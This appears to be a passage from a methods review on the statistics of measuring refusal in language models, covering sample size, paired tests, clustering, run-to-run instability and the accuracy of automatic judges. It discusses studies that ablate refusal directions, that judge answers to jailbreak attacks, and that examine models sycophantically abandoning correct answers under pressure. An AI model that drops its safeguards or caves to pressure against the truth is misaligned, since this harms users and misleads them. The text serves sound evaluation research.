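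Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p. For 90 in 100 it runs from 83 to 94 percent, and for 0 in 100 from 0 to 3.7 percent. Steering towards refusal in Vauban's test gave a result of 2 in 4, for which the interval runs from 15 to 85 percent.

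### Two conditions on the same prompts

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts before steering and 90 of the same prompts afterwards. Only the discordant prompts, whose outcome changed, provide evidence about which condition produces more refusals. There are 10 of these if steering only added refusals, but it may have added 14 and removed 4, or added 18 and removed 8. We would expect the 18 to 8 split if outcomes before and after steering were unrelated, since 90 percent of the 20 prompts answered before steering is 18 and 10 percent of the 80 refused is 8.

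The exact McNemar test treats each discordant prompt as a fair coin toss. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. For a split of 10 to 0, that is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002.

The standard error of the difference also depends on the split. Each prompt contributes +1 for a new refusal, −1 for a lost one and 0 otherwise. With b new refusals and c lost ones, the variance of these contributions is

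V = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

and the standard error is √(V/n). The last column of the table comes from a calculation explained below.

| New and lost refusals | Exact McNemar p | Standard error of the difference | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.002 | 3.0 points | about 70 |
| 14 and 4 | 0.03 | 4.1 points | about 135 |
| 18 and 8 | 0.08 | 5.0 points | about 200 |

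The averages are 80 and 90 percent in every row. Readers who see only the averages have to treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, which gives the 5.0 points in the bottom row. Miller therefore advises researchers to analyse the difference on each question whenever two models answer the same ones, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new data. The gain depends on roughly the same questions being hard for both models, which is usually a safe assumption when comparing one model before and after steering.

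Reblitz-Richardson's activation test on OLMo produced 33 new refusals and 17 new answers, which gives p = 0.03. If the same net rise of 16 had come from 16 new refusals and no new answers, p would have been 0.00003. Readers don't have to guess when a paper reports both counts, as *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusal in models that accept images, does for every comparison.

The McNemar test detects only a net change. If steering created 20 refusals and removed 20 others, p would be 1 even though 40 decisions had changed. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness tests of medical AI, reports simulations in which the test almost never detected effects that alternated in direction from case to case. One way to catch such effects is to compare the number of changed answers with the number that change when the unaltered model runs twice.

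### How many prompts are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. To count as significant, a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true difference δ, and 80 percent of them will clear that bar if δ lies another 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ has to be 2.80 standard errors, which gives

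n = 2.80² × V/δ²

For a 10-point difference, δ is 0.10 and V is 0.09, 0.17 or 0.25 in the three rows of the table, which gives 71, 133 and 196 prompts. The formula is the simplest case of Miller's sample-size formula and relies on a normal approximation. The exact McNemar test needs slightly more prompts, about 78 instead of 71 in the first row.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more prompts. A 5-point difference takes about 560 prompts if 18 percent of them are discordant. In Miller's example, a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions.

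The number of discordant prompts limits what McNemar's test can find. Five prompts that all change in the same direction give p = 0.06, so no result with five or fewer can reach 0.05. Researchers planning a study rarely know how many prompts will be discordant, and guessing the difference between the averages is not enough. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) makes the same point about clinical trials. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfair treatment, raised its refusal test from 30 to 50 prompt pairs after a power calculation. With 12 discordant pairs out of 50, the test would still reach 80 percent power only if each discordant pair had at least an 87 percent chance of favouring the same side. If the tendency were 3 to 1, the test would need about 30 discordant pairs to reach that power.

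The same formula, solved for δ, gives the smallest difference that a finished study could reliably have detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to models that answer questions about videos. On 200 questions, one method won on 18 and the other on 17, a difference of half a point. But with 35 discordant questions, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points. The result rules out a large advantage for either method but not one of a few points.

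None of this undermines the main result of the 2024 refusal study. When ablation cut Llama-3 8B's refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01, at least 94 of 100 prompts changed, far more than sampling error could plausibly explain. Later disputes are often about smaller differences, such as whether using several directions improves on using one. Wang and colleagues, who found little improvement, used 50 prompts per setting. If one direction and several gave different results on 18 percent of those prompts, the study could reliably have detected only gains of at least about 16 points, or somewhat less because it sampled three answers per prompt.

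### A hundred prompts that count as fewer

The formulas so far assume independent prompts. Suppose a test set consists of 25 harmful requests, each in four paraphrases, and the model always treats the four alike. The set then has only 25 independent observations. At a refusal rate of 90 percent, the standard error is √(0.09/25), or 6 percentage points, instead of the 3 points expected from 100 independent prompts.

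Real paraphrases fall somewhere between identical and unrelated. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for this:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different prompts in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such pairs, each counted in both orders. If prompts in a cluster tend to score on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary error was 0.44, so ignoring the clusters made the result look about three times as precise as it was. On RACE-H, another reading test, adjusting for clusters increased the error by only 10 percent.

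Data in refusal studies can be clustered when prompts paraphrase one another, when they share a template with one word changed, or when several answers are sampled for each prompt. Wang and colleagues used 50 prompts with three answers each, but these 150 answers are not independent observations. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8, the 150 answers carry as much information as about 58 independent ones.

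The adjustment also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow on small benchmarks, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage.

### A pattern that disappeared

A small sample misled researchers in a study of sycophancy rather than refusal. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged their answers. The four scripted challenges were plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and a claim that everyone else disagreed. When the original answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one a little over 40 percent of the time. Sometimes they withdrew the answer without giving another, which the researchers call abandonment.

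In a pilot with 50 questions, Qwen abandoned its answer in 5 of 24 exchanges with the "everyone disagrees" challenge and in none of the 72 others. If five abandonments fell at random among the 96 exchanges, the chance of all five landing in that group would be 0.0007. The pattern also seemed easy to explain, because this challenge asked the model to double-check, which might prompt a model to say that it cannot verify anything. But the pattern disappeared with about four times as many questions, when Qwen abandoned 9 of 636 answers, only two of them after that challenge.

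Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the pilot pattern was noise, but chance alone does not explain it well. The original p-value is too small because they tested the pattern only after noticing it, and other challenges or outcomes could have stood out instead. However, allowing for a dozen possible patterns still gives a p-value of about 0.008, and the pilot's 5 in 24 is far above the later 2 in 159 (p = 0.0005 if the two runs are independent samples). A change in the questions or the grading may have contributed.

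Testing more questions does not protect against every accident of this kind. In the full study, Llama gave in to the emotional appeal but not to plain doubt on 32 questions, and the reverse on 8 (p = 0.001 after correction for several comparisons). But each challenge had a single fixed wording. A larger follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), used five wordings per challenge, and the effect did not hold up in Llama. The original p-value did not account for variation between wordings, and the intervals in this section likewise do not account for the uncertainty from testing few models.

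### Directions that fit only their own data

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a direction in the residual stream that predicts whether a model will give in. They took the difference in means between exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer and exchanges in which it kept the right one. To test the direction, they measured each exchange's component along it and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen switch has a higher component than a randomly chosen hold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

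In the pilot, with 26 exchanges of each kind, the AUROC was 0.81. This score may be inflated because each exchange was scored against an average that included it. With so few examples in 1,536 dimensions, a difference in means can separate even randomly labelled ones.

The researchers therefore fixed a stricter procedure in advance. They compared switches and holds within the same question, so that the direction could not just pick out hard questions. They then left out one question at a time, computed the direction from the others and used it to score the exchanges of the omitted question. They also shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole calculation to see what the method produces from meaningless data. A usable direction had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 and exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

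The pilot's 0.81 fell to 0.53 when scored this way. In the full study, the best directions reached 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, so both failed. The same procedure found a direction for whether a prompt contained a challenge at all, with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. This positive control shows that the method can find a direction when there is one.

The follow-up covered eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. No direction passed in models below 7 billion, but one passed in Qwen2.5 7B (0.78), Qwen2.5 14B (0.72) and Llama-3.1 8B (0.71). The last two scores are close enough to the threshold that they could easily have missed it.

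Studies of refusal directions are less prone to this error when they test a direction by intervening on new prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did. The procedure is most useful for papers that report only how well a direction separates two sets of prompts.

### Ten to twenty prompts per condition

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how a model words its refusals. Gemma 2 9B tends to cite harm when it refuses harmful requests, and to describe itself as a language model when it refuses questions about its own instructions. The researchers used 10 prompts per category to find a direction for each kind of refusal, and 10 to 20 prompts for each ablation result. They repeated only the main wording experiment on the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

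The ablation switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely tied to harmful requests. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 20 out of 20 to 11 out of 20, or 55 percent. Because the model had refused every prompt before, all nine prompts whose outcome changed did so in the same direction, which gives p = 0.004. The ablation almost certainly had an effect, but its size is unclear. The Wilson interval for the remaining refusal rate runs from 34 to 74 percent, so the ablation may have removed anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds of refusals.

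In the reverse test, activating the harm features made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, with an interval of 8 to 29 percent. Activating the features for questions about the model itself produced 7 refusals in 50, and random features produced none in 150 trials. Those trials used three random sets of features on the same 50 questions. The upper limit on the true refusal rate with random features is about 2 percent if all 150 trials are treated as independent, and about 6 percent if only the 50 questions count. The harm features still produced more refusals than each random set, 8 to 0 (p = 0.008). The difference between 8 and 7 is too small to show whether the harm features are stronger than the features for questions about the model.

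The main wording experiment used only 10 prompts, but it is more convincing because its effect was large and consistent enough to show in a small sample. Adding the harm direction while the model answered questions about itself raised its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random vectors instead gave rates of 1.1 to 2.2. Five of the ten answers contained no such words before steering, but all ten contained at least 3.8 per 100 tokens with it.

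### Running the same prompts again

A model's answer to a single prompt can also change from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). A language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

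Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. The table shows the share with more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
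| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These rates overstate the noise in a study that runs each prompt once. A prompt counts as unstable if even one run differs from the rest, so more runs give a higher rate. Larsen found that single answers from Llama matched the majority label over five seeds 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Merging partial compliance with refusal cut the average share of unstable prompts from 25 to 11 percent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so a test set without them may show less noise.

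The changes at temperature 0 are the most surprising, since greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Llama gave five identical answers for 73 percent of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 percent. The likely cause is small rounding differences on the graphics processors, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. The judge also gave different labels to identical answers. In their follow-up, Aamir and Bin Adil found that running a model at half precision changed about one label in ten.

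These figures imply that two greedy runs of Qwen 2.5 under the same conditions would differ on four or five prompts in 100. A steering study that reports different results on five prompts therefore shows very little unless nearly all of them changed in the same direction, and even then p is at least 0.06.

Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of prompts. Miller separates the two. With K answers per prompt, the variance of the average score is

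(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Suppose a model always refuses 85 of 100 prompts, never refuses 5 and refuses the other 10 half the time. The variance between prompts is 0.065 and the variance within them is 0.025. One answer per prompt gives a standard error of 3.0 points, and unlimited answers per prompt would only reduce it to 2.5. Extra prompts would be a better use of the computing time than extra answers.

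Repeating each prompt helps more in a paired comparison, because differences between prompts largely cancel and noise within prompts makes up more of the remaining variation. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes what the test measures. A model that refuses a prompt in 55 percent of ordinary runs may refuse it every time under greedy decoding. Most refusal studies use greedy decoding, which makes them easier to repeat, but their refusal rates may differ from what users see at higher temperatures.

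### Resampling the internal findings

Claims about a model's internal parts also vary with the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for circuits, the subnetworks of important connections. They used three language tasks unrelated to refusal and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). For each, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats (a method called bootstrapping), and searched for the circuit again with each dataset.

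The study compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. The average was 0.56, so two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Changing the search method could reduce the overlap further. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuit from one variant of the method had an index of 0.09 with the typical circuit.

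Fresh datasets from the same generator gave a higher average, 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. It is odd that new examples changed the result less than resampling the old ones did. Bootstrapping may exaggerate the instability, because each sample contains only about 63 percent of the original examples. Many of the Llama circuits also had fewer than 30 connections, and replacing two connections out of seven lowers the index to 0.56.

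Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under bootstrapping exceeds 0.8. They attribute part of the instability to the connections, whose measured importance varies a lot between inputs. Because researchers keep only the connections that score above a cutoff, small changes in the scores produce different circuits.

A refusal direction avoids that last step because it is an average and has no cutoff. This fits the earlier finding that directions computed from 32 prompts per class had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with one computed from thousands. The warning applies more directly to choosing a layer, listing top features or identifying a circuit, such as the one Cheng and colleagues found for refusal steering.

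### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm in one of 20 cases where there is no effect. A study that runs 20 independent tests of interventions that do nothing has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one significant result. Studies that compare several directions, layers and models can easily involve 20 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. Aamir and Bin Adil made six comparisons per model, so a p-value had to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, to count as significant. The Holm correction gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on until one fails.

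Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to nine models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models give 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, including one of 1.3 points, were significant at the 5 percent level before correction but not after. The answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of these gaps.

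A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. Readers cannot check this unless the researchers fixed their list of comparisons in advance. The correction also reduces statistical power, so a study with many comparisons needs more prompts or a short list of main comparisons.

### When a rerun finds nothing significant

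If steering raises the true refusal rate from 80 to 90 percent, and outcomes are as loosely related as in the bottom row of the earlier table, a study with 100 prompts has a power of about 50 percent. Two laboratories that ran this experiment perfectly would disagree on significance about half the time, and one of them might report a failed replication.

In a very small sample, a difference can miss the usual 0.05 significance threshold even when every disagreement points the same way. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares automatic and human judges on at most eight audio clips per condition. In some conditions, the judges disagreed on five clips and all five favoured the same judge, which gives p = 0.06. The paper rightly treats these results as underpowered, not as evidence against a difference.

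It is also a mistake to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. In their follow-up, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the capitulation direction in three models. The rate of switching to a wrong answer fell by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen 7B (95 percent interval from a fall of 1.2 to a fall of 8.3), fell by 2.1 points in Qwen 1.5B (from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1), and rose by 1.4 points in Llama 8B (from a fall of 2.0 to a rise of 4.8). They conclude that only the strong direction in Qwen 7B affects behaviour.

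The comparison with Llama supports this. The two effects differ by 6.2 points, with an interval of about 1 to 11 estimated from the published intervals. The two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, with an interval of about −3 to 8, so the direction that failed the validation test in Qwen 1.5B may have worked just as well. As a share of each model's switches, the gap is wider (about 27 percent against 5 percent) but still borderline.

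A rerun counts against an earlier finding when its confidence interval excludes an effect of the original size. A rerun with 100 prompts can easily do this if the original claim was a 90-point drop in refusal. If the claim was a 10-point change and the true effect is zero, a rerun needs about 140 to 200 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of excluding a 10-point change. This assumes that the model refuses 18 to 26 percent of the prompts in one condition but not the other. The rerun needs more prompts if the true effect is smaller than claimed but not zero.

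## How much does the result depend on the judge?

The calculations in the last section assume that every label is correct. But judges make mistakes, and a larger test set does not lower their error rate. A judge that misses four in ten refusals will miss about 4,000 in 10,000. How much these mistakes affect a finding depends on what the researchers asked the judge to decide and whether it errs equally often in the conditions they compare.

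### Refusing and not helping

Whether a model refused is a separate question from whether it gave harmful help. A phrase list can be used only to detect refusals, because it can't distinguish usable instructions from nonsense. Classifiers such as Llama Guard come closer to detecting harmful help, because their developers trained them to recognise unsafe content. A language model or a person can judge either, using the researchers' written criteria.

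Checking whether a model refused often gives a different result from checking whether its answer was unsafe. According to the two judges Arditi and colleagues used, for example, at least 14 percent of Llama-3 8B's answers after ablation were neither refusals nor unsafe.

Studies define "refusal" differently. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it declines, deflects or gives a safety warning instead of the requested content. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) counts only answers in which the model says it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. A reply that criticises a stereotype but doesn't address the request is a refusal under the first definition but not the second.

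Zhang and colleagues' narrow definition of refusal produces consistent labels. Their judge agreed with itself on a second run, and with another judge, at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.96. But these labels don't measure whether a model that stops saying "I cannot" starts to help, so Zhang and colleagues also labelled real compliance in one experiment on Qwen3.5-4B. Nearly all of the change in refusal there was matched by an opposite change in real compliance. Subtracting a direction associated with harm-related words lowered refusal by 8.0 percentage points and raised compliance by 7.2, while adding it raised refusal by 8.6 points and lowered compliance by 8.2.

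### The same answers under two judges

Zhou and colleagues tested models on harmful requests written partly in English and partly in another language. They translated either the part that asks for something, such as "write a script", or the part that names the harmful act. Two other language models, one from Anthropic and one from Alibaba, labelled every answer for refusal and for unsafe compliance. Neither company had made any of the tested models.

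In a pilot, the two judges agreed almost perfectly on refusal, with a kappa of about 0.95 for answers from both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. They agreed much less on unsafe compliance, with a kappa of 0.47 for Gemini's answers and 0.21 for DeepSeek's.

When the two judges disagreed about unsafe compliance in Gemini's answers, the second judge was nearly always the one that marked the answer as unsafe. The first judge marked 152 of 2,376 answers as unsafe. The second marked 147 of those 152 and 266 others, which raised the unsafe rate from 6.4 to 17.4 percent. Their disagreements about refusal were split 25 to 24, so the refusal rate hardly changed. The second judge probably needed less practical detail to mark an answer as unsafe.

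The difference between conditions varied much less from judge to judge than the unsafe rate did. Translating the harmful part of the request raised unsafe compliance by 11.5 points according to the first judge and 9.9 according to the second. These figures count a prompt as unsafe if either of two answers was unsafe, so they are not quite comparable with the 6.4 and 17.4 percent. A judge with a lower threshold for calling an answer unsafe adds unsafe labels in both conditions, and many of these cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

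Judges that agree on most labels can still produce different estimates of an effect. The judges agreed on about 98 percent of individual refusal labels, yet the estimated drop in refusal from translation was 11.0 points with one judge and 8.8 with the other, a larger difference than for unsafe compliance. The few labels they disagreed on were not spread evenly across the conditions.

In the main experiment, with new prompts and answers, the same two judges reached a kappa of 0.88 on unsafe compliance for both models. For DeepSeek, that is a rise from 0.21. Part of the explanation may lie in how kappa works:

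κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If nearly all answers are safe, two judges will agree on nearly all of them by chance. This happened with GPT-5.4-mini, which Zhou and colleagues added later. One judge marked 5 of its 2,691 answers as unsafe and the other marked 19, with one answer in common. They agreed on 99.2 percent of the answers, but chance agreement was 99.1 percent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.08.

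Zhou and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with DeepSeek, where the share of unsafe answers was 1.0 percent in the pilot and 4.4 percent in the main experiment, but they did not test this. The pilot judges also read at most 4,000 characters of each answer, while the later judges read all of it, which could have contributed to the difference.

Changing the judge moved the estimates in the four main comparisons for Gemini and DeepSeek by at most 1.1 points, but it changed which ones were significant. DeepSeek refused 5.3 points more often when the asking part of the prompt was translated into Spanish than when the harmful part was. Both judges gave this estimate, but the first judge's labels split the discordant prompts 12 to 2 (p = 0.013), while the second judge's p-value of 0.006 matches a split of 11 to 1. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values were 0.065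 with the first judge and 0.025 with the second, so the result was significant at the 0.05 level only with the second judge.

### Checking judges against people

Two automatic judges can agree and still be wrong, so Zhou and colleagues also had two people label 185 answers from the main experiment and its later extension. The raters did not know which model or condition an answer came from, or how the judges had labelled it. They agreed with each other on 183 of the 185 refusal labels and 182 of 183 unsafe labels, and the researchers settled the remaining cases.

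Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) did a similar check on a phrase list in *Look Before You Steer*. They steered models towards refusal with single features from sparse autoencoders, then compared the list's labels for 160 answers with those of what they call an independent judge. The table below covers both checks. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the judge being checked finds. Specificity is the share of other answers that it leaves unmarked, and precision is the share of its positive labels that are right.

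| Judge and question | Checked against | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list, refusal | independent judge, 160 answers | 57.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| First language model, refusal | people, 185 answers | 98.8% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| Second language model, refusal | people, 185 answers | 99.4% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| First language model, unsafe compliance | people, 185 answers | 93.3% | 96.5% | 70.0% |
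| Second language model, unsafe compliance | people, 185 answers | 93.3% | 95.9% | 66.7% |

The phrase list was almost always right when it marked a refusal, but it missed more than two in five refusals, mostly those without a stock phrase.

The language-model judges did well on refusal. On unsafe compliance, the first judge agreed with people on 96 percent of answers, yet 6 of the 20 answers it called unsafe were safe. Only 15 of the 185 answers were truly unsafe, so even a low rate of false alarms among the other 170 produced a large share of its unsafe labels. Its precision, the share of its unsafe labels that were correct, was 70 percent, but with counts this small the true figure could be well above or below that.

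Precision also depends on how common refusals are, so it does not carry over from one study to another. Half of Khan and colleagues' sample were refusals. If the same list were used on a model that actually refused only 5 percent of prompts, as might happen after ablation, the list's precision would fall to about 71 percent even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Correcting a refusal rate

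If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true refusal rate from the observed one. The judge's positive labels come from refusals that it caught and from other answers that it mislabelled:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

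For Khan and colleagues' phrase list, the denominator is 0.575 + 0.9875 − 1 = 0.5625. If a model's refusal rate measured with the list is 30 percent, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.9875 − 1)/0.5625, or about 51 percent.

Any error in the estimated sensitivity also affects the corrected refusal rate. The sensitivity estimate of 57.5 percent comes from 80 refusals and has a 95 percent interval of about 47 to 68 percent. The corrected refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from 43 to 63 percent, before allowing for sampling error in the 30 percent.

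A sensitivity measured on one set of answers may also be wrong for another. Arditi and colleagues' phrase list gave unaltered Llama-3 8B a refusal score of 0.95. Correcting that score with Khan and colleagues' figures gives an impossible refusal rate of 167 percent. This could be because the two lists differ, but the more likely reason is that ordinary chat models refuse harmful requests in stock phrases that a list can easily find, while steered models often phrase their refusals differently.

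The correction can also fail in the other direction, by producing a negative rate. The first language-model judge had a specificity of 96.5 percent on unsafe compliance, so it should mark about 3.5 percent of answers as unsafe even if a model never gives harmful help. It marked only about 0.2 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's answers as unsafe, so the corrected rate would be negative. The judge's specificity for that model must have been at least 99.8 percent. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly everything, and plain refusals are hard to mistake for harmful help.

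### Errors that change with the treatment

Suppose a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in two conditions. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

This kind of error makes an effect look smaller, but it cannot create an effect or reverse its sign as long as the judge is better than chance. With the phrase list above, a true rise of 18 points would appear as a rise of 10. The formula no longer holds if the treatment changes the judge's accuracy, which steering can do.

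Khan and colleagues compared the phrase list with the independent judge at eight steering strengths from 0 to 20. The two agreed on 78 percent of answers overall, but on only 60 percent at a strength of 10 and 50 percent at 20, because the steered models often produced repetitive text that contained no refusal phrases.

Half of the sampled answers at each strength were refusals. If there were 20 answers per strength, as the design implies, the list's labels differed from the judge's on 18 of the 40 answers at the two highest strengths. Only one of the list's errors in the whole sample was a false alarm, so at least 17 of those 18 were missed refusals. The list's sensitivity was therefore 15 percent or less at the two highest strengths (two or three of 20 refusals), compared with more than 70 percent at lower strengths (43 or 44 of 60).

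Errors of this kind can make refusal appear to change when it has not. If a model truly refused 60 percent of prompts at every steering strength, the list would report about 44 percent at low strengths and 10 percent or less at high ones. Correcting both rates with the overall sensitivity of 57.5 percent would make the false drop larger, because it divides both by 0.575.

The right label for incoherent text is also unclear, because such text neither refuses nor helps. A judge with only two labels has to choose one of them, and that choice can decide whether strong steering seems to increase or reduce refusal. Wang and colleagues' coherence requirement avoids this problem. Khan and colleagues discarded incoherent answers, which made up about 24 percent of answers at one layer. That limits labelling errors, but the remaining answers may not be typical of that steering strength.

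Khan and colleagues mainly asked why some features need less steering than others. They recorded the lowest strength at which each feature raised refusal by 10 points, and found that features whose directions lie close to many others tend to need less. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.546. They argue that the true relationship is probably stronger, because a list that misses refusals adds noise. That argument assumes the list misses refusals at random, but it misses more of them at high strengths. It may also miss more for some features than for others, depending on how each feature makes the model phrase a refusal. These errors could weaken or strengthen the correlation, and relabelling the stored answers with a better judge would show which.

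### How much bias survives a paired comparison

*The Uncontrolled Variable* compares how often models refuse harmless but sensitive-sounding requests with and without a blank image attached. On three of four commercial models, the image raised the refusal rate by 23 to 51 percentage points. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labelled the answers, and the researchers tried to measure its labelling error directly.

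Comparing the same prompts with and without the image cancels any overcounting of refusals by the judge only if the overcounting is equal in both conditions. The judge might overcount more when an image is present, because the image might make a model hedge or add disclaimers without changing whether it answers.

The researchers tested for this using 100 answers that a person had labelled without seeing the judge's verdict. Of these, 49 were answers to text-only requests and 51 were answers to requests with an image. The judge overcounted refusals by 4.1 percentage points in the text-only group and 7.8 points in the image group. A paired comparison would not remove the bias from this difference, which is 3.8 points when calculated from unrounded figures, with a 95 percent interval from −8.3 to +15.9 points.

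The best estimate of the bias is small, but the interval is wide. If the bias were 15.9 points, a measured rise of 51 points would shrink to about 35, and a rise of 23 would shrink to about 7. The test therefore supports the large effects but leaves the smaller ones in some doubt, as the paper acknowledges. Reducing the margin of error from 12 points to 3 would take about 16 times as many labels, or roughly 800 per condition. The labelled answers also came from another study, in which the images carried content relevant to the request, so the bias for blank images could differ.

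Relabelling the stored answers with other judges gave more reassuring results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a different developer, found 2 to 12 points more refusal than GPT-5 mini in every condition. But on a larger sample of 300 prompts, the effects of attaching an image stayed close:

| Model tested | Effect with GPT-5 mini as judge | Effect with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +52.3 points | +57.0 points |
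| GPT-4o mini | +36.3 points | +34.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +34.7 points | +34.7 points |

The second and third models swapped ranks, but they were already less than 2 points apart. In a separate test with a line drawing instead of a blank image, a rise of 10 points (p = 0.021) became 8 points (p = 0.096) under a third judge. Absolute rates of harmful compliance were far less stable, differing between judges by a factor of two to four on the same answers. The judges disagreed mainly about whether partly finished code counts as harmful help.

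The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. When the researchers ran GPT-5 mini a second time on the same 100 answers, 2 verdicts changed and the measured effect went from 33 points to 35. Larsen likewise found different labels for identical answers. Two changed labels matter little for an effect of that size, but they would amount to 40% of a 5-point effect on 100 prompts.

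In both this study and Zhou and colleagues', people checked the judges' verdicts on text from unsteered models. These checks don't show how accurate the judges would be on steered text, where Khan and colleagues' phrase list did worst. The hand-reading in the study of activation consistency training began to fill this gap.

### Judges that do little better than guessing

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more critical of automatic judges. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and collected answers from four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27B Gemma and Qwen3 32B), using plain prompts and several published attacks. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or more as harmful. They compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and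 Llama Guard 3.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' average accuracy was 57 percent according to the text and 53 percent according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On plain prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for the 27B Gemma. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much, since JailJudge's AUROC for Llama's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

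The correction formula is almost useless when the judge's accuracy is this low. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 54 percent makes the formula's denominator 0.08. Each percentage point of error in the observed rate then becomes 12.5 points of error in the corrected rate.

These results do not show that the judges are wrong about half of all answers. To save labelling effort, the researchers had people rate only answers that another automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also meant that this judge had misclassified every harmless answer in the sample, and other judges could well make the same mistake.

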